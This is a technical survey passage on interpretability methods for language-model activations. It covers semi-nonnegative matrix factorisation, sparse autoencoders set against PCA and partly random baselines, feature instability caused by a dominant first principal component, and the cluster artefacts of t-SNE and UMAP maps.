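$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Rotating the features by 45 degrees and adjusting the coefficients to match would leave the product unchanged, but it would give one of the first two tokens a coefficient of −0.71, which the nonnegativity constraint forbids.

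Requiring nonnegative coefficients still does not determine the features uniquely. If we replace $z_1$ with $z_1' = z_1 - 0.5z_2 = (2, 1.5, -0.5)$, the first token becomes $z_1' + 0.5z_2$, and all the coefficients are still nonnegative. Because $Z$ can have negative entries, we can always move the features further apart in this way without worsening the fit. Limiting the number of neurons per feature helps. Both original features use two neurons and $z_1'$ uses three, so a limit of two would rule out $z_1'$.

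The algorithm alternates between two updates. With $Y$ fixed, the features follow from least squares,

$$Z \leftarrow HY^\top(YY^\top + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

where the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. With $Z$ fixed, the coefficients follow from

$$Y \leftarrow Y \circ \sqrt{\frac{[Z^\top H]_+ + [Z^\top Z]_-\,Y}{[Z^\top H]_- + [Z^\top Z]_+\,Y}},$$

where the division and square root work entry by entry, $[\cdot]_+$ keeps the positive entries, and $[\cdot]_-$ keeps the sizes of the negative ones. Each coefficient is multiplied by a nonnegative factor, so it can shrink towards zero but cannot cross it.

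For the third token, with the correct features and a poor initial guess of $(2, 0.5)$, the first update gives

$$y_1 = 2\sqrt{\frac{4 + 0.5}{5 \times 2}} \approx 1.34, \qquad y_2 = 0.5\sqrt{\frac{1 + 2}{2 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.87.$$

Two more updates give $(1.14, 1.01)$ and $(1.07, 1.04)$, approaching the true amounts of $(1, 1)$.

During training, Shafran and colleagues kept only the largest 1% of each feature's entries by absolute value and set the rest to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves about 143 of 14,336 neurons. For GPT-2 Small, which has fewer neurons, they kept 5%. Keeping 5% or 10% in Llama gave equal or lower steering scores at every layer they tested, while concept detection scores rose at some layers and fell at others. Starting from K-means clusters reduced the average number of iterations from 3,325 to 1,484 and made little difference to the scores.

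### One hundred features from 200 sentences

Shafran and colleagues used a very small data set of 200 sentences. They took 20 concepts from a public catalogue of SAE features and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. They then fitted SNMF with 100 to 400 features to the activations these sentences produced in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small.

In the first test, GPT-4o-mini described each feature based on the passages where its coefficient was highest, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five that did not. More than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to the matching sentences. If the descriptions were unrelated to the features, about half would. The scores were similar to or higher than those of public SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

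To test steering, they amplified 100 features one at a time, using the same prompt and rating scheme as in the MFA tests. They tried seven strengths and both signs, with eight continuations each, and kept the best combined score for each feature. SNMF beat the public SAEs at every layer tested in Llama and Gemma. It also often matched or beat the difference of means, which they computed from 72 sentences with each concept and 72 without.

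The absolute scores are low. Out of a maximum of 2, SNMF averaged 0.10 at Llama's first layer and 0.45 at layer 23, its best layer. The standard deviation across features at layer 23 was 0.32, so many features had almost no steering effect. As in the MFA tests, SNMF and the public SAEs also had different targets, and features from 20 chosen concepts may be easier to express than 100 random entries from a huge dictionary. The difference of means is a better comparison, because Shafran and colleagues computed it for both SNMF's concepts and the SAEs'.

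Another difficulty is that, in later layers, the descriptions came from the words that a feature's output direction most directly promotes or suppresses. Steering with that direction and checking whether those words appear therefore partly tests whether subsequent layers leave the direction unchanged. This applied to all the methods, so it doesn't necessarily favour SNMF, but it makes the scores weaker evidence that a feature represents a concept in the model's own processing.

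Shafran and colleagues also trained SAEs with 100 features on the same 200 sentences, and SNMF beat them. This comparison uses the same data and dictionary size for both methods, but the setting suits SAEs badly. Even after a search over 252 SAEs, training was unstable, and features were active either too often or never. The result is a good argument for SNMF when data are scarce, but Shafran and colleagues did not test either method with thousands of features.

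They left out PCA and ICA because earlier studies had found them worse than SAEs at causal tests. One of those studies, by Cunningham and colleagues, used an ICA baseline that Liu and Han consider too weak. Leaving out PCA matters more than leaving out ICA. Like their method, PCA can summarise 200 sentences with 100 directions, so fitting it to the same MLP activations would have shown how much the nonnegative coefficients and the sparse features contribute.

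### Groups of neurons within groups

Shafran and colleagues also applied SNMF to its own output. After the first fit, they factorised the feature matrix $Z$ into a smaller set of broader features with nonnegative coefficients, and repeated this with 400, 200, 100 and 50 features. In GPT-2 Small, on sentences about units of time, features for single days merged into groups such as the weekend, which then merged into a general feature for days of the week.

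The features for the seven days shared a core set of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. To test whether these groups affect the output, Shafran and colleagues amplified them in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the day names' logits, the scores that determine next-word probabilities. Amplifying the shared neurons raised all seven logits by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. In one of the two exceptions, amplifying Saturday's neurons also raised Sunday's logit.

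This is stronger evidence than a tree of labels, because shared and separate neurons had clearly different effects. A general disturbance of the model would not easily explain the opposing effects within each group, although amplifying the same number of random neurons would have been a useful control.

In a broader test, Shafran and colleagues examined 93 parent features in Llama and 67 in Gemma, from 873 sentences about objects and their parts. For each parent, they collected the ten words that each of its child features promoted most and checked how many were among the parent's top 50. In Llama 46% of the words were, and in Gemma 37%, compared with 5% and 0% for unrelated features. They call this strong evidence that the hierarchy is a systematic property of the MLP's activation space.

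The baseline is too easy to beat to support that conclusion. The second factorisation writes each child as a nonnegative sum of parents, so a child tends to point in a similar direction to its largest contributors and therefore to promote similar words. The procedure would produce parents that resemble their children from almost any collection of vectors. Running it on an untrained network, or on features with their entries shuffled, would show how much of the 46% comes from the factorisation itself.

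## Sparse dictionaries against PCA and random baselines

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid ICA's limit of one component per dimension, because their dictionaries usually contain several times more directions than the activation has dimensions. With the same number of coefficients per token, SAEs reconstruct activations much better than PCA does. It is much less certain that these directions are the ones the model uses, and SAEs with partly random weights do nearly as well on some of the usual tests.

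### A factor model with more factors than dimensions

An SAE approximates an activation as $x \approx \mu + Dz$, the same form as in factor analysis. But factor analysis has far fewer factors than dimensions, and each factor generally has a nonzero value in every row. In an SAE, the matrix $D$ has $m > d$ columns, each a feature direction of length 1, and the coefficients in $z$ are nonnegative and mostly zero.

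A small network computes the coefficients. For centred activations, the standard version that Karvonen and colleagues describe consists of an encoder and a decoder,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(E(x-\mu) + b\big), \qquad \hat x = \mu + Dz,$$

and training adjusts $E$, $b$ and $D$ to minimise

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The second term, the *L1 penalty*, is $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients, and it pushes small coefficients to zero. The directions need a fixed length because the network could otherwise double a direction's length and halve its coefficient, which would halve that coefficient's penalty without changing the reconstruction.

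The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain nonzero. Suppose an activation contains one feature with strength $a$ and the encoder assigns it coefficient $z$. The loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a strength of 1 becomes 0.8, and any strength below 0.2 becomes zero.

TopK SAEs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest positive coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so training minimises the squared error alone. This avoids the shrinkage but gives every token the same limit on coefficients. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more coefficients than others. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold below which its coefficient is zero. Matryoshka SAEs learn features at several levels of generality at once.

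### Three directions in a plane

The smallest example of superposition that defeats PCA has three features in two dimensions. Let the feature directions be unit vectors 120 degrees apart,

$$u_1 = (1, 0), \qquad u_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad u_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),$$

and let each activation equal one of them, with equal probability. The mean is zero, and the covariance is

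$$C = \frac13\sum_{i=1}^3 u_i u_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance is ½ in every direction, so PCA has no preferred axis and any single component leaves an FVU of 0.5. Whitening does not help because the data are already white apart from their scale. ICA can return at most two components.

An SAE with three directions and $k = 1$ can reconstruct the data perfectly. With $D = (u_1, u_2, u_3)$, $E = D^\top$ and no bias, the encoder's scores for the activation $u_1$ are $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. ReLU turns them into $(1, 0, 0)$, and the decoder returns $u_1$. No other set of three directions gives zero error with one coefficient per activation, so in this case low error identifies the true features.

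That guarantee no longer holds when $k$ is larger. If $k = 2$, any three directions that surround the origin can reconstruct every point in the plane, because each point lies between two of them. The true directions therefore have no lower error than countless other sets of directions.

The example also shows why superposition needs features to be rare. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are present together, the same encoder (now with $k = 2$) gives the scores $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1)$, so both coefficients are half their true value. If all three features are present, they add up to zero, and the activation is the same as if none were present. The encoder is a single matrix multiplication followed by a cut-off, so it is fast enough for billions of tokens, but it does not search for the best combination of features.

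### Matching the budget

Two principal components would also reconstruct the three-feature data perfectly, but would usually need two coefficients where the SAE needs one. A comparison therefore has to fix the number of coefficients, which the PCA baseline in Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench does not do. They fit PCA on 200 million activations and treat every component as a feature, so PCA reconstructs perfectly but uses about as many coefficients as the activation has entries (2,304 for Gemma-2-2B). This baseline can test whether single components match concepts, but it doesn't measure how well PCA summarises an activation in a few numbers.

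Delisle and Tan ran a matched test in middle layers of nine models. Because PC1 often dominates the variance, they measured only the error outside it and gave each method 64 coefficients:

- *Fixed PCA* uses the next 64 principal components for every token.
- *Adaptive PCA* chooses, for each token, the 64 components with the largest squared coefficients.
- The TopK SAE has $k = 64$ and a dictionary of $4d$ directions.

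The table gives the FVU outside PC1 for six of the models.

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Adaptive PCA separates two possible reasons for the SAE's advantage. Like an SAE, it can use different directions for different tokens, but those directions must come from the orthogonal principal components. Across the nine models, varying the directions by token accounts for 23% to 57% of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE. The rest comes from the SAE's learned dictionary, which is larger and need not be orthogonal.

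If anything, the test favours PCA, because PC1 doesn't count towards its coefficients, while the SAE has to use some of its 64 to represent it. The scores come from activations that were available for fitting both PCA and the SAEs, and from only one SAE per model, but neither limitation seems to matter much. On held-out text, the average SAE error was 0.14 for GPT-2, 0.26 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.21 for Gemma-2-2B.

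The SAE has a larger budget in another sense, because a sparse code must also record which coefficients are in use. Choosing 64 of the 9,216 directions in the Gemma-2-2B dictionary takes about 547 bits. At 16 bits per coefficient, that is enough for about 34 more components in fixed PCA, or 98 in total. The first 64 components explain 48% of the variance outside PC1, and no later component can explain more than the average of those 64. The extra 34 could therefore lower the FVU from 0.52 to 0.27 at best, still above the SAE's 0.21.

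Dictionary size had a fairly small effect on error in a separate GPT-2 experiment. Halving the standard SAE's dictionary to 1,536 directions raised its median error from 0.149 to 0.176. Halving the number of coefficients to 32 raised it to 0.183, still about half the error of adaptive PCA with 64 coefficients.

The case against PCA for compact reconstruction is therefore strong, but SAEs still leave a non-negligible error. When Delisle and Tan replaced the activations in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with their SAE reconstructions, next-token loss rose by 0.08 to 0.09 nats.

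### Low error with the wrong features

The sparsity rule itself can favour features that do not match concepts. Suppose one feature stands for "mammal" and another for "pig". Every pig is a mammal, so a faithful code needs two coefficients for the word "pig". If the "pig" direction includes the mammal part, one coefficient is enough, and the "mammal" feature becomes a feature for "mammal except pig". Karvonen and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. For example, a feature for words starting with S may be active on 95% of them and inactive on an arbitrary 5%.

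In tests, larger SAE dictionaries reconstructed activations better but generally had more absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed somewhat worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but had the least absorption and the best scores on several other measures. SAEs also reconstruct much better than PCA, but do not reliably do better on other measures. On MIB's city attributes, SAEs and PCA scored within four points of each other.

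Artificial data allow a direct check because the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random unit directions. Each activation contained 20 features on average, each with a random positive strength. All features were equally common in one version of the data, while in the other their probabilities ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16, to imitate the many rare features in real models. The SAEs also had 3,200 directions, with a target of 20 active coefficients. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some SAE direction exceeded 0.8.

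When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were more common than others, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

The feature probabilities help explain the 7 to 9%. The most common 9% of features account for 59% of all occurrences, and the rarer half account for less than 1%, so learning the rare ones does almost nothing to reduce the squared error an SAE is trained on. This doesn't explain the result for equally common features. TopK's success there shows that the data were sufficient to identify the directions, so the other three must have learned wrong directions that reconstruct reasonably well. Korznikov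 and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit allows fewer such alternatives, much as $k = 1$ does in the three-feature example.

Reconstruction error is still useful for comparing SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four types, each with 20 and with 100 active coefficients, on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations with correlated features. Across these eight SAEs, the rank correlation between explained variance and average similarity to the true features was 0.98. But the absolute values are misleading, since the lowest-ranked SAE explained 77% of the variance with an average similarity of only 0.31.

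Recovery also depends on how the researcher scales the data. Squared error gives more weight to directions with large values, so SAEs share PCA's sensitivity to scale. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, combined two of 16 known directions at a time in eight dimensions, then stretched some dimensions up to 100 times more than others. The average similarity between learned and true directions was 0.84 when the SAE was trained in the coordinates in which the features were generated. It fell to about 0.5 when the stretching did not match, even though the data contained the same information. By a rough estimate, random directions would also score about 0.5 in so few dimensions. No scaling was best for all the data sets, and nobody knows the right coordinates for a real model.

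### Partly random SAEs as a baseline

True features are unknown in real models, so Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores if it cannot learn some of its parts. They trained SAEs on 500 million tokens from three layers of two models, together with three restricted versions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the feature directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
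- With a *frozen encoder*, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and only its threshold and decoder direction learn.

The table shows explained variance, sparse probing accuracy and scores on RAVEL, the attribute-editing test, for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 directions and 160 active coefficients at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | RAVEL |
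|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated labelling, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current tests cannot confirm that features are meaningful. They stress that they are criticising the tests, not judging SAEs.

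The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. The soft-frozen baseline matches it on RAVEL but scores 13 points lower on probing with five features. The frozen decoder comes close on probing with one feature but leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as the trained SAE.

The soft-frozen decoder is also far from random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which can give it a similarity of about 0.6 with any feature it turns towards. The best match among 73,728 random directions would be around 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has essentially no chance of reaching an arbitrary true feature exactly, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment. Their results with a stricter limit of 0.95 are better evidence for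 their view. That limit still allows a similarity of about 0.3, but RAVEL fell only to 0.68 and one-feature probing to 0.64. They also observed that a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, while most of its directions were still close to their starting points.

The frozen decoder in the table still contains some information about the model, because its random directions were drawn from a Gaussian with the covariance of real activations, which is the same information that PCA uses. With directions drawn uniformly, explained variance fell to 0.43 and one-feature probing to 0.67. The encoder was fully trained in both cases. Labelling and probing depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so they cannot detect a random decoder. The version with random encoder weights did much worse on labelling, with only about 30% of its features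 scoring above 0.7.

RAVEL involves the decoder, but an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to no effect. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the restricted versions 0.48 to 0.52. The two groups scored similarly mostly because none of the SAEs could edit the attributes cleanly.

The statistics don't support a claim of equality either. With three training runs per version, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-feature probing, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. So few runs could easily miss a real difference in the other comparisons.

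The criticism of one-feature probing and labelling still holds despite these objections. Karvonen and colleagues report that probing the raw entries of the residual stream at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B gives about 0.65. A trained SAE scores about 7 points higher, and a decoder with random directions achieves more than half of that gain. A paper that reports only good labels and accurate one-feature probes has therefore not shown that its SAE found the right directions. But the large gap in reconstruction is good evidence that trained directions describe the activations far better than random ones.

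### Features that change from run to run

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only about 30% of the features in SAEs for Llama-3-8B recur with a different random seed. They also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features between runs than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity.

Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared if the other SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In their smaller dictionaries, 47% to 66% of features were shared. They also ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. In most models, the most important features were shared less often than the rest, contrary to what one would expect.

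| Model | All features shared (%) | Top 50 shared (%) | Top 50, SAE trained without PC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47 | 5.5 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62 | 4 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 | 39.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48 | 6 | 99.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58 | 87 | 93.5 |

The cause is the dominant PC1 that massive activations create. Take a signal $av$ along PC1, with $a > 0$, and any unit vector $u$ orthogonal to $v$. The two directions

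$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

reconstruct the signal exactly if each has the coefficient $a/(2\cos\theta)$, because their parts along $u$ cancel. This works for every choice of $u$ and every angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees. A TopK SAE has no reason to prefer one solution over another as long as it stays within its budget, so each training run can split PC1 among a different set of features. Delisle and Tan call these features *tiles*. They found 38 to 106 per model, about 1% of the features in use, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred in another run.

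The same cancellation explains why tiles rank as important. Removing both directions leaves a squared error of $a^2$. Removing only one leaves

$$\frac{a^2}{4\cos^2\theta},$$

which is $a^2$ at 60 degrees and $3.7a^2$ at 75 degrees. Most of this error lies along $u$, where the original activation had nothing. The loss rises sharply because the edit has created a large artificial signal, not because the tile represents something the model needs. To test this, Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top 50 features that lay outside PC1. In GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, this reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage, even though the reconstruction of PC1 stayed intact.

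An L1 penalty favors one solution. The two coefficients in the example add up to $a/\cos\theta$, so splitting the signal at 60 degrees incurs twice the penalty of a single feature along PC1. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or error. This fits the earlier finding that SAEs with an L1 penalty are more stable.

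The more direct solution is to remove PC1 before training and add it back to the reconstruction. The last column of the table shows the results of this method, which reduced the harm from putting reconstructions into the model by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 11% in the others. For an existing SAE, it is enough to exclude from the ranking features with some alignment to PC1. This removed 0.7 to 3.9% of the features, and 77.5 to 96% of the new top 50 recurred.

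Excluding PC1-aligned features from the rankings makes them only modestly more useful for changing a model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan edited five top-ranked features to switch a model's verb between "is" and "are". The exclusion raised the success rate from 0% to 9% in GPT-2, to 32% in Pythia-1.4B and to 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The rate stayed at about 65% in Gemma-2-2B, where the original top features were already stable.

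Tiling also explains only a small part of the instability. With PC1 removed, still only 44 to 68% of all features recurred. Some of the remaining instability may come from the same rotation ambiguity as in factor analysis. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Delisle and Tan, found that individual features often fail to recur, but the subspaces they span largely recur. They also found that the stable features carry most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction.

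Comparing subspaces makes sense only for small groups of features, because a whole SAE dictionary normally spans the entire activation space. Delisle and Tan compared groups of PC1-aligned features in their standard SAEs, measuring overlap as the average squared cosine between the subspaces. The overlap was 0.36 in Qwen-2.5-7B (0.04 for random subspaces of the same size), 0.60 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.31 for random) and 0.68 in GPT-2 (0.59 for random). These groups recur more than chance predicts, but only partly. Before naming a single SAE feature, a researcher should therefore check that the same direction appears in a second training run.

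## t-SNE and UMAP maps of activations

Many studies of activations also include a map, because nobody can look at thousands of dictionary directions at once. A *neighbour embedding* places each activation in two or three dimensions and is designed to keep nearby points close together. The usual methods are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Their maps often show groups that don't appear in a plot of the first two principal components. The activations may have a structure that PCA cannot describe, but PCA could also have needed a few more components, or the mapping method could have created the groups.

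### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE starts by turning distances into probabilities. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, write the probability that point $j$ is a neighbour of point $i$ as

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

Each point has its own width $\sigma_i$. The researcher chooses a *perplexity*, which is roughly the effective number of neighbours per point, and t-SNE adjusts each width until the entropy of that point's probabilities equals $\log_2$ of the perplexity. Suppose a point has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3. With $2\sigma_i^2 = 4$, their probabilities are 0.62, 0.29 and 0.08. The entropy is 1.25 bits, so the perplexity is $2^{1.25} \approx 2.4$. A smaller width would put more of the probability on the nearest neighbour. For $n$ points, t-SNE then combines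 the two conditional probabilities for each pair into $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$.

In the map, where point $i$ has position $y_i$, the similarities have a heavier tail:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

t-SNE computes the similarity of two points in the map as $1/(1+d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between them. The heavy tail of this function compensates for the lack of room in a plane, where at most three points can all be equally far apart, compared with eleven in ten dimensions. Similarity falls to a hundredth of its maximum at a distance of about 10, whereas with $e^{-d^2}$ it would do so at 2.1. Moderate gaps in the data can therefore become wide gaps in the map.

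t-SNE moves the points to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities,

$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}},$$

whose gradient is

$$4\sum_j (p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,\frac{y_i-y_j}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}.$$

t-SNE pulls a pair of points together if $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$ and pushes them apart if it is smaller. Because $p_{ij}$ weights each term of the divergence, separating two close neighbours increases the divergence much more than placing two unrelated points side by side.

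### How UMAP differs

*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) divides t-SNE and UMAP into two phases. Each method first builds a weighted graph of neighbours, then lays it out using attraction and repulsion. In t-SNE, the graph's weights are the values $p_{ij}$.

UMAP links each point only to its $k$ nearest neighbours. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two points and $\rho_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbour, the weight is

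$$v_{j|i} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

with $\sigma_i$ chosen so that the weights from point $i$ add up to $\log_2 k$. The nearest neighbour always has weight 1, however far away it is. UMAP merges the two directions with $v_{ij} = v_{j|i} + v_{i|j} - v_{j|i}v_{i|j}$, so weights of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.8.

The similarity in the map is $w_{ij} = 1/(1+\alpha\|y_i-y_j\|^{2\beta})$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on how tightly the researcher lets points pack together. UMAP minimises

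$$-\sum_{i<j}\big[v_{ij}\log w_{ij} + (1-v_{ij})\log(1-w_{ij})\big].$$

The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. Computing the second term for every pair would be slow, since 10,000 points form 50 million pairs. UMAP therefore samples links in proportion to their weights, pulls the two points in each sampled link together, and pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen points. Different random draws lead to different maps.

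### What the map leaves out

Two groups with no strong links between them barely attract each other, so the distance between them in the map is a poor measure of their distance in the data. The map also loses density, because t-SNE and UMAP rescale distances separately around each point. A tight group and a loose one can therefore come out the same size.

The axes have no meaning either, because rotating a t-SNE map by any angle leaves every $q_{ij}$ unchanged. Each axis of a PCA plot, by contrast, is a known direction in activation space. In standard use, neither t-SNE nor UMAP converts a map position back into an activation, so researchers can't compute an FVU or steer a model along a direction in the map.

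Isomap and PHATE are designed to keep more of the data's large-scale arrangement than t-SNE and UMAP. Isomap measures distances along the shortest paths through a neighbour graph, then finds map positions that match those distances. PHATE derives its distances from random walks over such a graph, which helps to keep gradual transitions continuous.

### Starting positions and a prior PCA step

Suppose three groups lie on a line in the order A, B, C, too far apart to have strong links. A map with the order A, C, B has almost the same loss, so the starting positions largely determine which order appears. With random starting positions, the order is mostly due to chance. Many t-SNE programs start from the first two principal components, and UMAP usually starts from a layout computed from its neighbour graph. If a map that started from PCA shows its groups in a sensible order, that order may come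 from PCA.

Initializing with PCA can also carry over PCA's problems. If massive activations dominate PC1, one of the two starting axes mostly separates a few extreme rows from the rest.

Researchers often also run PCA on the data before computing neighbours, to save time and remove noise. Ning and colleagues reduced their LLaMA vectors from 4,096 to 512 dimensions before making maps. Later steps cannot recover information in the discarded components, so it is worth checking whether keeping more components changes the map.

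### What t-SNE exaggerates

Earlier theorems had shown that t-SNE displays clusters when the data contain well-separated ones. Bergam and colleagues asked whether a clustered map implies clustered data, and proved that it does not. Their main proofs rest on the fact that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

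In the earlier example with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, adding 100 to each squared distance changes the distances to 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44. The farthest neighbour is now only 4% farther away than the nearest, instead of three times as far, but the probabilities are still 0.62, 0.29 and 0.08.

Data with these distances always exist, because moving each point $\sqrt{C/2}$ along an extra axis of its own adds exactly $C$ to every squared distance. As $C$ grows, the data approach a regular *simplex*, an arrangement in which all points are equally far apart.

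Bergam and colleagues measured clustering by the *silhouette score*. If a point's average distance is $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other cluster, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. Distances of 1 and 10 give 0.9, while distances of 10 and 11 give 0.09. They proved two results about clusters:

- For any clustered data set, there is an impostor whose average score is as small a fraction of the original as you like, but which has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score close to zero.
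- Any two t-SNE maps with the same number of points can come from data sets whose squared distances differ by less than 1%, or by less than any other percentage.

They also built such data, including an impostor for measurements of 2,638 single cells. The distances between its points were nearly equal, but its map was hard to tell from the real one. Separately, they started from 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Different changes produced strikingly different maps.

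The first result doesn't mean that clusters in a map are usually false. The impostor keeps the original order of distances, so the map still shows correctly which points are closest. Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can even be useful, because independent noise in many dimensions has roughly that effect. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the dimension grew, but the map of these real clusters hardly changed. However, researchers can't judge how strong the clustering is from the width of the gaps.

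t-SNE can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated clearly. They then added a single "poison point" at the mean of the data, and the separation disappeared from the map. PCA is immune to this change, because a point at the mean leaves the principal directions as they were.

This happens because, in high dimensions, the overall mean can be closer to a point than other points in its cluster are. If each coordinate has variance 1 within a cluster, two points in the same cluster are about $\sqrt{4{,}000} \approx 63$ apart, but the overall mean can be only about 45 from each of them. A point added at the mean therefore becomes nearly every point's nearest neighbour. By a rough calculation, it receives more than half of each point's probability at a perplexity of 30. Keeping the perplexity at 30 also requires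 larger widths, which blurs the difference between the two clusters. For a perplexity of 1, Bergam and colleagues proved that one added point can make clustered and unclustered data impossible to tell apart.

A milder version of the problem appears in language-model vectors. In a test on 1,024-dimensional RoBERTa vectors for 2,225 news articles, adding 220 points made by averaging article vectors with cluster centres could halve the map's silhouette score. Adding 1,100 distant outliers instead left the clusters intact.

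t-SNE tolerates outliers, but it can't show how extreme they are. Each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however remote it is, so some attraction to the other points always remains. In a large map, the gap between one point and all the others can never exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest is less than one unit wide). In practice, it seldom exceeded 0.2 times that width. An activation a hundred times longer than the others could therefore end up at the edge of an ordinary group, whereas it would clearly stand out in a PCA plot.

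UMAP shares many of these faults, but the evidence comes from experiments rather than proofs. It gave similar maps for the single-cell data and the impostor, though with the clusters in different places, and it was just as unstable for nearly equidistant points. A single poison point disrupted the map less than in t-SNE, but several could still change the clusters considerably. UMAP also tended to place outliers inside clusters rather than at their edges.

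### Attention outputs, MLP outputs and positions

Ning and colleagues used PCA and UMAP to compare the vectors that attention modules and MLPs add to the residual stream in GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. In the middle layers, the two kinds of vector occupied different regions under both methods, so the finding does not depend on UMAP.

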